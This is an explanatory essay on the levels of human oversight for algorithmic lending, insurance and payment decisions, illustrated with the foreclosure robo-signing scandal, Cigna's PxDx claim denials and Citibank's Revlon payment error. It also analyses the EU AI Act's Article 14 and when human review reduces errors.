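# Levels of oversight for algorithmic financial decisions

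## Three levels at which a financial algorithm can be overseen

Banks, insurers and trading firms use software to decide who gets a loan, what an insurance policy costs, which claims to pay, which payments to block and when to buy or sell. These are algorithmic financial decisions when a model makes or largely determines them. A model here is a method that turns data about a case into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will stop paying.

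US lenders have been legally forbidden to discriminate for nearly fifty years and have relied on algorithms for most of that time, according to *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026). The use of algorithms is also spreading. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 196 British financial firms in 2026 and found that 86% used AI of some kind, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Of the 105 firms that answered the full survey, 80% had AI agents, meaning systems that plan and take actions rather than only producing a score or a text. But just 2% let agents act with broad autonomy, and no more than 9% expected to have agents trading, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers within a year. Most algorithmic decisions about customers therefore probably still come from simpler methods, such as a credit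 score and a cut-off.

Firms have limited staff to oversee algorithmic financial decisions. An employee who is rereading one loan application can't also be testing the model used for all of them. Public authorities face the same trade-off, with far fewer staff than the firms they oversee. Where staff should focus depends on what can go wrong between an application and its result, and on who is in a position to notice.

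### One loan application

Much of the decision on a loan application is made before the applicant applies. The lender, or a company that sells it scores, looks through records of past borrowers for characteristics associated with repayment and fits a model to them. The model learns weights, which determine how much each characteristic counts. Managers then choose a cut-off score based on how much risk the lender wants to take. The weights and the cut-off are both parameters, meaning numbers that determine how the system behaves.

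Then a woman applies for a credit card. According to *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2007), from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), one of the US bank supervisors, her file will typically hold a signed application, proof of identity and some evidence of her financial capacity, such as a credit report. The model turns the file into a score. In the simplest version, application scoring, she gets points for characteristics such as her income, her years in the job and whether she rents or owns her home, and the score is the sum. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter for bank examiners whose text dates from 2007, also describes the FICO score, which ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt in the next 24 months. The classic FICO score runs from 300 to 850. If the lender's cut-off is 640, she is approved with a score of 655 and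 refused with 630.

Some lenders use two scores, each with its own cut-off. Applicants who pass both get the card, and those who fail both do not. Passing only one puts an applicant in what the FDIC calls a gray area, where the lender needs a further rule or a human judgement. An employee who reviews individual decisions may also override the model.

The last level is the outcome: whether the woman keeps up her payments over the next two years. The lender can learn this from its own records only for people it approved.

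### Where oversight can act

The FDIC chapter describes a realistic fault in this process. Some banks have not reported their customers' credit limits to the credit bureaus, and a scoring model may then use a customer's highest past balance in place of the missing limit. Suppose the woman has another card with a limit of $5,000. She owes $900 on it and has never owed more than $1,000. She is using 18% of her limit, but the model computes 90%, which makes her look like a borrower in trouble, and her score falls below the cut-off.

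Oversight at the *transaction level* applies to each single decision, before or as it takes effect. For example, a reviewer opens an applicant's file, notices the missing limit, asks her for a card statement and approves the application. This fixes only her case. The check can also be an automatic limit, a software rule that blocks or stops a transaction without waiting for a person, such as a rule that no new customer gets more than $20,000 of credit.

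Oversight at the *design level* covers the model's purpose, data, training, testing and parameters, both before use and at each change. Someone who tests how the model treats missing fields can find the substitution and remove it, which fixes the problem for every applicant whose bank does not report its limits. This level also includes validation, in which people who did not build the model check that it is sound and fit for its purpose.

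At the *audit level*, people review many decisions together once the model is in use, through monitoring, sampling and tests of outcomes. An analyst might compare the model's past predictions with what then happened, which bankers call back-testing, and find that customers with cards from certain banks repay much better than their scores predicted. The analyst can find this without already suspecting the credit limits. But the finding may come a year or two after the woman was refused, and fixing the fault still means changing the design.

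Some cases are close to the boundary between two levels. A manager who moves the cut-off from 640 to 650 is changing a parameter, so overseeing that change is design-level work even if the model has been in use for years. If a lender holds back a day's decisions until someone has reviewed the batch, that review is transaction-level oversight because it happens before any applicant hears the outcome. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) makes a similar division beyond lending, splitting the governance of AI systems into work at design time, run time and review time.

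### In the loop and on the loop

Much of the debate about human oversight uses two terms that can each apply at more than one of these levels. *Human-in-the-loop* means that a person reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it. *Human-on-the-loop* means that a person watches a running system and can intervene. The OCC, which supervises US national banks, uses close equivalents in the framework it gave its examiners in November 2026. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, states that the person on the loop needs both the authority and the practical ability to intervene.

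*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a person in the loop from a person on the loop by what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision can go out, the person is a "gate" and is in the loop. If the decision goes out anyway, the person is a "switch" and is on the loop. For example, a loan officer is in the loop if an approval waits for the officer's click, however routine the clicking has become. If the approval goes out after thirty minutes unless the officer objects, the officer is on the loop, although the screen and the file may be identical. *Human sign-off*, a person's approval that a decision needs before it takes effect, is always a gate.

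Other writers use the phrases more loosely, partly because the phrases come from different fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to three of them. In aviation, the human is a user who must prevent harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human authorises an action, and in machine learning, the human provides labels or corrections that train the system further. A person who labels training data would be working at the design level and would have no say over any particular loan.

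"On the loop" is also used broadly. In *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, it refers to supervision of a system's aggregate behaviour. Baum and Laux also include weekly audits and limits that people set in advance. Under the narrower definition, the level of oversight depends on what the supervisor can see and stop. Someone who watches individual payments and can stop one of them is working at the transaction level. Someone who sees only totals on a dashboard and can switch the model off is doing very prompt audit-level monitoring.

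### The lender's oversight and the supervisor's

So far "oversight" has meant work inside the lender, which usually divides it among three groups. The business line makes the loans, uses the model and employs the reviewers. The risk function checks the business line's work and often validates the models. Internal audit checks whether the other two are doing their jobs. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, for instance, internal audit generally judges whether a bank's model controls are rigorous and effective, without repeating the validation. An internal auditor may examine sign-off, validation or monitoring, so internal audit is not the same as the audit level.

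A supervisor is a public authority that oversees financial firms. Its examiners spend much of their time checking how a lender oversees its own lending. The FDIC tells examiners to check whether a bank's managers understand their scoring models, validate them regularly, and read reports on how the models and decisions to override them have performed.

| Level | Inside the lender | The supervisor |
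|---|---|---|
| Transaction | Reviewers approve or override single decisions; software applies automatic limits | Examiners read a sample of files and the lender's reports on overrides |
| Design | Developers build and test the model; validators check it | Examiners assess the lender's validation, and in some fields the supervisor approves the model itself |
| Audit | Analysts monitor, sample and back-test | Examiners go through the lender's results or run tests on its data |

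Fair lending in the United States involves both kinds of oversight. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators. Every interviewee at a lender covered by the fair lending laws described a designated compliance unit. These lenders review their own models. Typically, the lender first rates a model by how much it could affect consumers. Staff then check its input variables for any that stand in for race or another protected characteristic, and they test the riskiest models for unequal effects on different groups.

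The supervisor sends examiners to check whether the lender does it properly, and can do so without waiting for a complaint. The federal agency that enforces employment law, by contrast, relies almost entirely on complaints. Black and colleagues found that these examinations were the main driver of the lenders' compliance work, though the current US administration is dismantling parts of the regime.

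The supervisor's reach is limited because the fair lending laws bind lenders but not companies that only sell credit scores. If the missing credit limit is a fault in a score the lender buys, the people able to fix it may work for a firm that fair lending examiners never visit. Bought-in systems are common. DIGIT reports that in the British survey, third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms classed as highly material.

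### A lender with a million applications

To compare the levels, suppose a lender receives 1,000,000 applications a year and its model decides 4% of them, or 40,000, wrongly. The volume is realistic for a large card issuer. The FDIC's *Credit Card Lending* describes card banks as having large volumes of accounts, highly automated systems and a reliance on scoring models. The 4% is an assumption, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

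A decision is "wrong" here if it differs from what the lender's own policy would give on the full facts. The woman with the missing credit limit was wrongly refused, because the policy would have favoured her if the model had been given the right figure. Approving a borrower who met every condition but later lost his job and defaulted is not wrong in this sense, since lenders expect some such defaults and price them in. If the policy itself is foolish or unlawful, a decision can be right by this definition and still be indefensible. The 40,000 does not include faults of that kind.

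Suppose the lender wants a person to sign off on every decision, and assume each file takes ten minutes. Reviewing every file would take 10 million minutes, or about 167,000 hours, which is the work of roughly 100 full-time reviewers. Each would review about 48 files in an eight-hour day, and on average two of those decisions would be wrong. Even a reviewer who never made a mistake would spend a little over four hours reading for each wrong decision found.

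At the audit level, one careful person can check a random sample of 1,000 files in about a month. The sample would turn up around 40 wrong decisions, for an estimated error rate of 4%, plus or minus about 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. Some 39,960 other wrong decisions would still stand, unless the 40 reveal a cause that someone can remove.

### The argument in five premises

The law firm Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* reports on a global survey which concludes that "traditional manual oversight" does not suit AI in finance. By contrast, the framework in *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) rates loan approval as high-risk and leaves the final decision to a loan officer or risk manager, who reads the model's recommendation, weighs circumstances such as a recent change of job, and approves or overrides it.

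The case for moving attention away from sign-off concludes that firms and supervisors should put most of their effort into the design and audit levels, and should require a person's approval only where there is a special reason for it. It rests on five premises:

1. Reviewers do not reliably improve decisions at volume.
2. A model's errors have shared causes, which people can find at the source.
3. Supervisors can judge models without being misled by the firms that build them.
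4. Monitoring finds soon enough what design review misses.
5. Firms and supervisors can prevent single catastrophic decisions, and meet the claims of individuals, without having a person sign off every decision.

The argument does not depend on all five in the same way. If reviewers reliably caught half of the lender's 40,000 wrong decisions and rarely spoiled a correct one, sign-off would have a real benefit. The dispute would then be about whether the money for 100 salaries would prevent more errors if the lender spent it on testing and monitoring. That depends on how the errors arise. If a few faults like the missing credit limit cause most of them, a small team could remove thousands at once. If each error has its own cause, such a team would find little, and reading files one by one looks better.

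Only part of the conclusion depends on the premise about supervisors. A lender could sensibly shift its own staff from sign-off to design even if no outsider could judge its models. But a supervisor who cannot judge the models and no longer reviews individual decisions has to rely on what the lender says.

Monitoring has to cover whatever design review could not foresee. This includes *drift*, a change over time in the applicants, or in how their data relate to outcomes, that makes a model less accurate. How quickly monitoring must catch a problem depends on the product. A card loan can take two years to go bad, while a faulty trading program can lose a very large sum in a few hours.

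The last premise is included because some individual errors do serious harm even when the average error rate is low. A single order or payment may be large enough to ruin a firm whose error rate is otherwise excellent. The woman whose card application failed wants her own refusal corrected, and a better model next year will not do that. The premise allows some sign-off, such as on the largest loans or on appeals, as long as the lender does not need it for all million applications.

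## What makes a human review of a decision real

"Human review" can mean four different jobs, which differ mainly in who chooses the cases that a person sees.

With sign-off on every decision, nobody chooses, because reviewers see every case.

When people review only flagged exceptions, a rule or the model itself selects the cases. If the lender with a million applications sends reviewers only the gray-area cases, and these are 3% of the total, it needs about three reviewers instead of 100. But reviewers never see errors in cases that look clear-cut. If the missing credit limit pushed both of the woman's scores well below their cut-offs, no gray-area rule would have sent her file to a reviewer.

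When review happens on appeal, applicants choose which decisions are reviewed. They know things about themselves that are missing from the model's data, and they have a reason to bring them up. But nobody appeals against a loan they should not have received, so appeals reveal only wrong refusals, and only those that applicants take the trouble to contest.

The last oversight role carries the power to stop the system. The person in that role may never review an individual application. Stopping the system may prevent many future errors, but it doesn't help applicants who have already been refused.

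### Five conditions

In the first three jobs, a reviewer is useful only if he or she would sometimes decide differently from the model, and for a good reason. That takes five things:

1. Authority: the reviewer can reverse the decision, and the reversal takes effect.
2. Information: the reviewer knows something that the model did not, or has a way to check what the model used.
3. Time: the reviewer has long enough to use that information.
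4. Competence: the reviewer understands the subject, and understands the system well enough to recognise a mistake.
5. No penalty for disagreeing: an override does not cost the reviewer pay, standing or a missed target.

Someone with the power to stop a system needs the same five, except that the information is about how the system is behaving overall.

The condition that firms most easily overlook is giving the reviewer enough information. Suppose a reviewer sees only the woman's score, the 90% figure for her credit use and the model's refusal. Even a senior reviewer with plenty of time would reasonably agree with the refusal, but would see the mistake in a minute if they also had her card statement.

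Hiring more reviewers gives each of them more time per file but does not by itself supply any of the other four conditions, so whether it would have prevented a failure depends on which condition was missing. The five conditions are only a minimum. Researchers have run experiments to test whether reviewers who have all five improve on the model.

Three well-documented failures illustrate the conditions. Only one involved software that judged cases, but in all three a person's approval was supposed to mean that someone had checked.

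### The foreclosure affidavits of 2010

In many US states, a lender must go to court to take a borrower's home. The mortgage servicer, the company that manages the loan, gives the judge an affidavit, a sworn statement of what the borrower owes. The judge can often rule on it without hearing a witness, so the court relies on the signature as assurance that somebody has checked the facts.

In 2010, employees of several large mortgage servicers admitted under oath that they had not personally checked the facts in foreclosure documents they signed. The Congressional Research Service's *"Robo-Signing" and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* uses "robo-signing" for the practice of having a few people sign such documents in bulk. One signer at Chase testified to having "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge", according to ProPublica's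 *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal*.

The testimony that set off the scandal came from Jeffrey Stephan, who led a document team at the servicer GMAC Mortgage. In the Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), he estimated that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, or about 400 a day. Outside law firms drafted the affidavits and filled in the amounts. Stephan's staff printed them, stamped his name on them and brought them to him in folders. He checked the principal, interest, late charges and escrow against GMAC's computer system, looked at the borrower's name and signed. He did not read the other paragraphs or look at the exhibits, and he never appeared before the notary.

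Stephan estimated that each affidavit of this kind took him five to ten minutes. In an eight-hour day, 400 documents would get an average of 72 seconds each. His estimate is still possible, because the 400 included deeds and other papers that may have needed only a glance. But even at five minutes each, he could have checked at most 96 affidavits a day, with no time left for anything else.

More time would not have fixed the larger problem, which was that his check covered only part of what could be wrong. In late 2010 the Federal Reserve and three other federal agencies examined 14 servicers, which together handled more than two-thirds of the market, and read about 2,800 foreclosure files. The borrowers in those files were seriously behind on their payments, and the servicers could generally show that they had the right to foreclose. At some servicers, though, the amounts in the affidavits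 did not match the records, typically by less than $500, and nearly half of these differences went against the borrower.

The examiners also found a small number of foreclosures that should never have gone ahead. A law for people in military service protected some of the borrowers, and others had just filed for bankruptcy or had qualified for a trial change to their loan terms. Someone who compares only four amounts and a name will not notice these problems. It is unclear how common such cases were. The examiners chose the files partly on complaints and their own judgement, and the agencies warned that the sample could not give a reliable estimate.

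Stephan's competence was also limited. He trained for the role by spending three days beside another team leader, with no written materials, and had no training in the court procedure in which the affidavits were used. It is harder to show that he would have been penalised for refusing to sign. His pay did not depend on volume, although the examiners criticised servicers for putting undue emphasis on output and deadlines.

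More signers would have helped a little, since the examiners found that most servicers had too few staff to check documents properly. But extra staff following Stephan's routine would have compared the same four amounts. Finding a bankruptcy or a soldier's legal protection requires checking other records, and software can do much of that for every file before a sale. According to GAO, the congressional audit office, the OCC told the larger national banks in April 2013 to have their servicers review each foreclosure before completing it, checking both legal compliance and whether the servicer had tried to avoid foreclosure. This is still transaction-level oversight, but it specifies what the reviewer should look for.

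The affair does not show that audits would have worked better. The 14 servicers ran few internal audits of foreclosure, and those audits missed the basic failures. The regulators then ordered outside firms to review two years of foreclosures, but ended the reviews early for most of the servicers. According to a later Federal Reserve report, starting in January 2013, 15 companies instead agreed to pay borrowers about $3.9 billion in cash and provide about $6.1 billion in other help.

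### Cigna's claims doctors

The American health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to handle bills for certain tests and treatments patients have already had. Cigna keeps a list of the diagnoses that justify each procedure, and software compares the codes on the doctor's bill with that list. If they match, Cigna pays automatically. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to decide whether the treatment was medically necessary.

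Of the four jobs, this is a review of flagged exceptions, with an appeal available afterward. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, obtained internal records of the doctors' reviews. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, taking an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 of them. Former Cigna doctors described approving denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," said one, who added that 50 claims took ten seconds.

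Cigna disputes much of this account. It describes PxDx as simple code matching for about 50 low-cost procedures, with no algorithm or AI. Cigna says it pays 94% of these claims automatically, and that the denials are less than 1% of all its claims. It adds that physicians can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code, and that most patients owe nothing extra because doctors in its network should not bill them for a denied claim. Cigna also says a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually, in groups of no more than 50, according to Becker's, in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*.

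Some of these points are relevant to how much harm the system did. But the 94% figure covers claims that no doctor saw, so it doesn't show how carefully doctors considered the others. The limit of 50 is also consistent with the former doctor's account of clearing 50 in ten seconds. Whatever the software is called, nobody can have read the files if the 1.2-second average is right.

These reviewers had the authority to approve a claim and, as doctors, the competence to review it. But they lacked time and used no information beyond the mismatch the software had found. The evidence on the fifth condition is mixed. ProPublica reports that medical directors received a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared, while Cigna says that its doctors have no incentive to deny claims. A scorecard can put pressure on people without affecting their pay, but the reporting doesn't show that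 any doctor faced consequences for working slowly.

A reviewer who looks beyond the codes can still get a decision wrong, and an independent review can correct it. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, though it is hard to see how he could have documented one without a test. Seven months after the blood draw, an outside doctor read the medical record and found the test necessary.

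Cigna estimated internally that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Axios reported in *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) that the chair of a House committee wrote to the company that the high rate of successful appeals suggested patients were paying for care their insurance should have covered. That may be so, but people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the success rate among appeals overstates the error rate among all denials.

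Spending ten minutes on each of the 300,000 denials in two months would have taken roughly 180 full-time doctors, and Cigna had a strong financial reason not to hire them. Former executives told ProPublica that a conventional denial, in which a nurse screens the claim and a doctor reviews it, can cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial, so a proper review would have cost more than it saved. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that before PxDx it had been cheaper for Cigna to pay claims of this size than to review them.

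Cigna therefore made the real decision on the nerve test when it put the test on the list. That design-level choice settled thousands of claims before any doctor clicked. Checking the list against medical evidence would have revealed more about whether Cigna was treating these patients properly than watching the doctors would have.

A federal judge in California has considered whether such a click counts as a doctor's decision. Some of the health plans that Cigna administers require a medical director to decide what is medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement because they were the ones using PxDx. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News's *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The US District Court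 for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the lawsuit continue and dismissed the rest, including the claims of three plaintiffs whose bills, according to Cigna, had not gone through PxDx. At that stage a judge decides only whether the plaintiffs have a plausible case. In its formal answer that May, Cigna (2025) denied that its decisions on the plaintiffs' insurance claims broke federal benefits law, and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

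### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

Citibank handled loan payments from the cosmetics company Revlon to its lenders. In August 2020, the bank intended to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. It instead sent nearly $900 million, most of it the bank's own money, repaying the whole loan about three years early.

Judge Jesse Furman's February 2021 ruling in the New York federal court describes how this happened. Citibank's loan software could make this interest payment only if staff entered it as a full repayment and diverted the principal to an internal account, which required filling in three fields. The employee who entered the payment filled in one. A second person checked the entry, and a senior manager gave final approval. All three believed that one field was enough. The software warned that funds would leave the bank, but the warning did not give the amount, and the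 staff were already expecting to send interest.

The approvers had the authority to stop the payment, and nothing in the ruling suggests that anyone would have been penalized for doing so. They also had more than a few seconds for each file. But they lacked competence in one narrow respect, since none of them understood how the three fields worked, and they had no information that did not depend on that understanding. The second and third approvers looked at the same screen as the first and read it the same way.

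The benefit of having three approvers depends on their making different mistakes. If each misses one error in ten, independently of the others, all three will miss one in a thousand. But if they share a false belief about the software, they will all miss every error that follows from it, and a fourth approver with the same training will miss them too.

Reviewers would have done better to ignore the fields and compare the total about to leave the bank with the $7.8 million due. Software can make that comparison too, and it can block the payment instead of showing a warning, which staff get used to dismissing. A Citigroup trader dismissed warnings in 2022 while entering a mistaken order.

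Citibank noticed the error the next day, when staff compared its accounts. It asked for the money back, but lenders who had received about $500 million refused, and Furman ruled that they could keep it. An appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2022, partly because the payment was odd enough to have put the lenders on notice of a mistake, according to Mayer Brown's *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win in $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022). Citibank settled with the last ten lenders that December (Law360, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*). The bank recovered most of its money through two years of litigation rather than through its controls.

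The reviewers in all of these cases had formal authority. Firms can grant it by writing it into a job description, which may be why reviewers often have it when the other conditions are not met.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, puts its main rule on human oversight in Article 14. The rule covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including AI that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals, though not AI that detects financial fraud. Developers must design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing it must be able to:

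- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

A bank could comply with Article 14 for credit scoring by having a person on the loop who can override individual results and halt the system. The article does not require anyone to sign off on each decision. It is largely a rule about what the software's design must make possible.

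Of the five conditions, the list covers authority well and information and competence in part. Another article of the Act requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The Act does not specify how long a review should take, and it does not protect overseers whose managers think they override the system too often. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, note that overseers may rely too heavily on the system, or lack the time or knowledge to challenge it. They find no provisions in the Act for oversight at the level of the organisation, and warn that explanations of a system's output can themselves encourage over-reliance.

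The item on automation bias is a weaker requirement than it seems. The three people at Citibank could all have passed a course on over-reliance and still approved the payment, because they had no independent figure to compare it with.

Banks do not have to meet these requirements for credit scoring until 2 December 2027. The EU's 2026 amendments to the Act postponed the original date of 2 August 2026. An applicant's right to ask for human intervention comes from a different law, the EU's data protection regulation, which the EU's top court applied to credit scores in its SCHUFA ruling.

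### State laws on insurance denials

Several US states have gone further than Article 14 by requiring a clinician to make an insurer's decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. A California law in force since January 2025 lets insurers use software to help judge whether care is medically necessary, but only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issue, may deny, delay or change care on those grounds. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each such denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on a recommendation from another source.

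The California law usefully covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so applying it does not require settling what PxDx is. Elizabeth Edwards, a lawyer at the National Health Law Program, believes that very simple algorithms and rule-based systems do much of the harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*. However, state insurance laws generally do not apply to employers that fund their own health plans, and such plans cover many Americans.

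Neither law sets a minimum time for each file. Arizona's comes closer to requiring a real review, since a doctor who clears 50 claims in ten seconds is plainly not judging each claim independently. A state insurance regulator could check this by asking how many denials each doctor issued and how many hours they worked.

The laws may not lead doctors to read many more small-claim files. If a proper review costs a few hundred dollars and the disputed test costs $350, an insurer that has to review each denial properly may find it cheaper to pay the claim.

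## Whether human reviewers improve a model's decisions

A reviewer with authority, information, time, competence and the freedom to disagree can still make a lender's decisions worse by overriding correct ones. When the model is usually right, most of the decisions under review are correct, so the reviewer has more chances to introduce errors than to fix them.

### When review reduces errors

Let *e* be the model's error rate, *s* the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and *f* the false-override rate, meaning the share of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly reverse. Out of all decisions, review corrects a share *s* × *e* and spoils a share *f* × (1 − *e*). It therefore reduces errors only if

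*s* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

The lender with a million applications has a model that gets 4% of them, or 40,000, wrong. Suppose it pays about 100 salaried reviewers, who catch half of the errors but wrongly reverse 5% of the 960,000 correct decisions. They remove 20,000 errors and add 48,000, so the lender ends up with 68,000 wrong decisions instead of 40,000.

These reviewers would need a false-override rate of about 2.1% to break even. A day's 48 files include two wrong decisions, and a reviewer who catches half of them corrects one, so the reviewer can make at most one false override a day.

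The limit depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. If reviewers always catch half of the errors, it works out as follows:

| Share of reviewed decisions that are wrong | False-override rate below which review helps |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 4% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 30% | 21.4% |

A better model therefore makes review harder to justify, even if the reviewers are as good as before. Overriding its decisions at random, which makes *s* and *f* equal, helps only if the model is wrong more than half the time.

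Some errors do more harm than others, and a simple count of errors doesn't reflect this. A lender may lose far more from a wrong approval than from a wrong refusal, while a refused applicant considers the wrong refusal worse. In the example, review would still do more good than harm if the average error it removed was more than 2.4 times as harmful as the average error it added.

Review also costs money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) includes this cost in a rule for software that reads financial documents. Let *q* be the chance that a decision is correct, *r* the chance that it is wrong after review, *c* the cost of a review and *L* the loss from an error. Accepting the decision has an expected loss of (1 − *q*) × *L*, and reviewing it has an expected loss of *c* + *r* × *L*. Review is better only if *q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*. For the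 lender's whole pool, *q* is 96% and *r* is 6.8%, so accepting decisions without review has the lower expected loss even if review is free.

### Reviewing only the uncertain cases

The result changes if reviewers see only the gray-area 3%, or 30,000 files. Assume the model gets 30% of them, or 9,000, wrong. At the same rates as before, reviewers correct 4,500 errors and wrongly overturn 1,050 of the 21,000 correct decisions. The lender's total falls from 40,000 wrong decisions to 36,550, with only three reviewers. If each review costs $10, reviewing these files saves money when a wrong decision costs more than about $87.

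The gain is modest because the other 31,000 errors are in files that look clear-cut. Better flagging would help only with errors that a flag can detect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates American food-benefit payments. Even when the AI flagged every detectable error, reviewing only flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target error rate. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised that number to 27.

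The calculation also assumes that reviewers are as good on uncertain files as on the rest, which is doubtful, since cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions. One of the researchers told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that the predictions made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident, but when it was uncertain, they did worse than with no help at all.

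If the lender's reviewers caught only 30% of the errors in gray-area files and wrongly reversed 15% of the correct decisions, they would correct 2,700 decisions and spoil 3,150. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), a study of AI planning, reports a similar result for an automated verifier that could overrule a majority vote among candidate plans. The verifier corrected 90 wrong choices and overturned 175 right ones. When it could intervene only on close votes, it corrected 38 and overturned 39 right ones.

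### The Joint Research Centre experiment

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory model. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes their three-step experiment.

In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. To represent job performance, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. To represent borrowing, they received 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30, and invested it in a project that turned it into 300. They could then send back any amount, and on average they returned 108.

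The researchers used the results to train a "generic" and a "fair" model for hiring, and another pair for lending. The generic models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair models left out gender and nationality, which lowered measured accuracy for lending from 91.7% to 84.5%.

That summer, 1,411 professionals, about half from banking and half from human resources, each chose between two applicants 12 times. 460 decided alone, 474 saw grades from a fair AI and 477 saw grades from a generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers told participants who saw grades which kind of AI had produced them, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

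The participants followed the AI's advice only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following either AI, but as a group they earned no more than the people who had no AI.

Even so, the advice changed their choices. People deciding alone favoured women and Germans. The fair AI's advice removed the preference for women but not the bias over nationality. With the generic AI's advice, people favoured men instead and discriminated more against Italians.

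The participants' own preferences also influenced their decisions. Beforehand, 51% had said they preferred male applicants and 60% had said they preferred Germans, though Germans and Italians each tended to favour applicants of their own nationality. These preferences influenced decisions about as much with either AI as without one. Participants overrode the fair AI partly to choose the kind of applicant they preferred, so some of their overrides restored a bias that the designers had removed.

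In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their employer's interests first and did not want to challenge company guidelines. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

The experiment's 55% figure can't simply be carried over to a bank. Returning money in a game is different from repaying a loan, the stakes were a few euros, and choosing between two people is different from approving or refusing one.

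The experiment is also limited because its reviewers had no useful information that the models lacked. The generic models used everything that participants could see about an applicant. The fair models ignored gender and nationality, which participants could see but were not supposed to use. The experiment is therefore good evidence about people who second-guess a model using the same data, but it shows little about a loan officer who can call the applicant.

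### Automation bias and loss of vigilance

The professionals in that experiment overrode the AI too often. Automation bias leads reviewers to do the opposite and accept nearly everything, so they catch few errors.

The effort required to correct a model seems to matter a good deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Many review screens also make overriding harder than approving, because approval takes one click and an override requires a written reason.

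The evidence is less clear on how strong the bias is among experienced staff. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online crowd workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by working fast. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field, and the few that found bias among such experts reported much weaker effects.

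A large field experiment supports the same conclusion. For *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), Lee, Alvero and colleagues built two equally accurate models for a selective American university and randomly chose which model's score admissions officers saw. The models disagreed about most of the 19,545 applications, but showing officers the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters, so the score was one input among many. However, officers who ignore an arbitrary score may also ignore a useful one, and there is no agreed right answer to check admissions decisions against.

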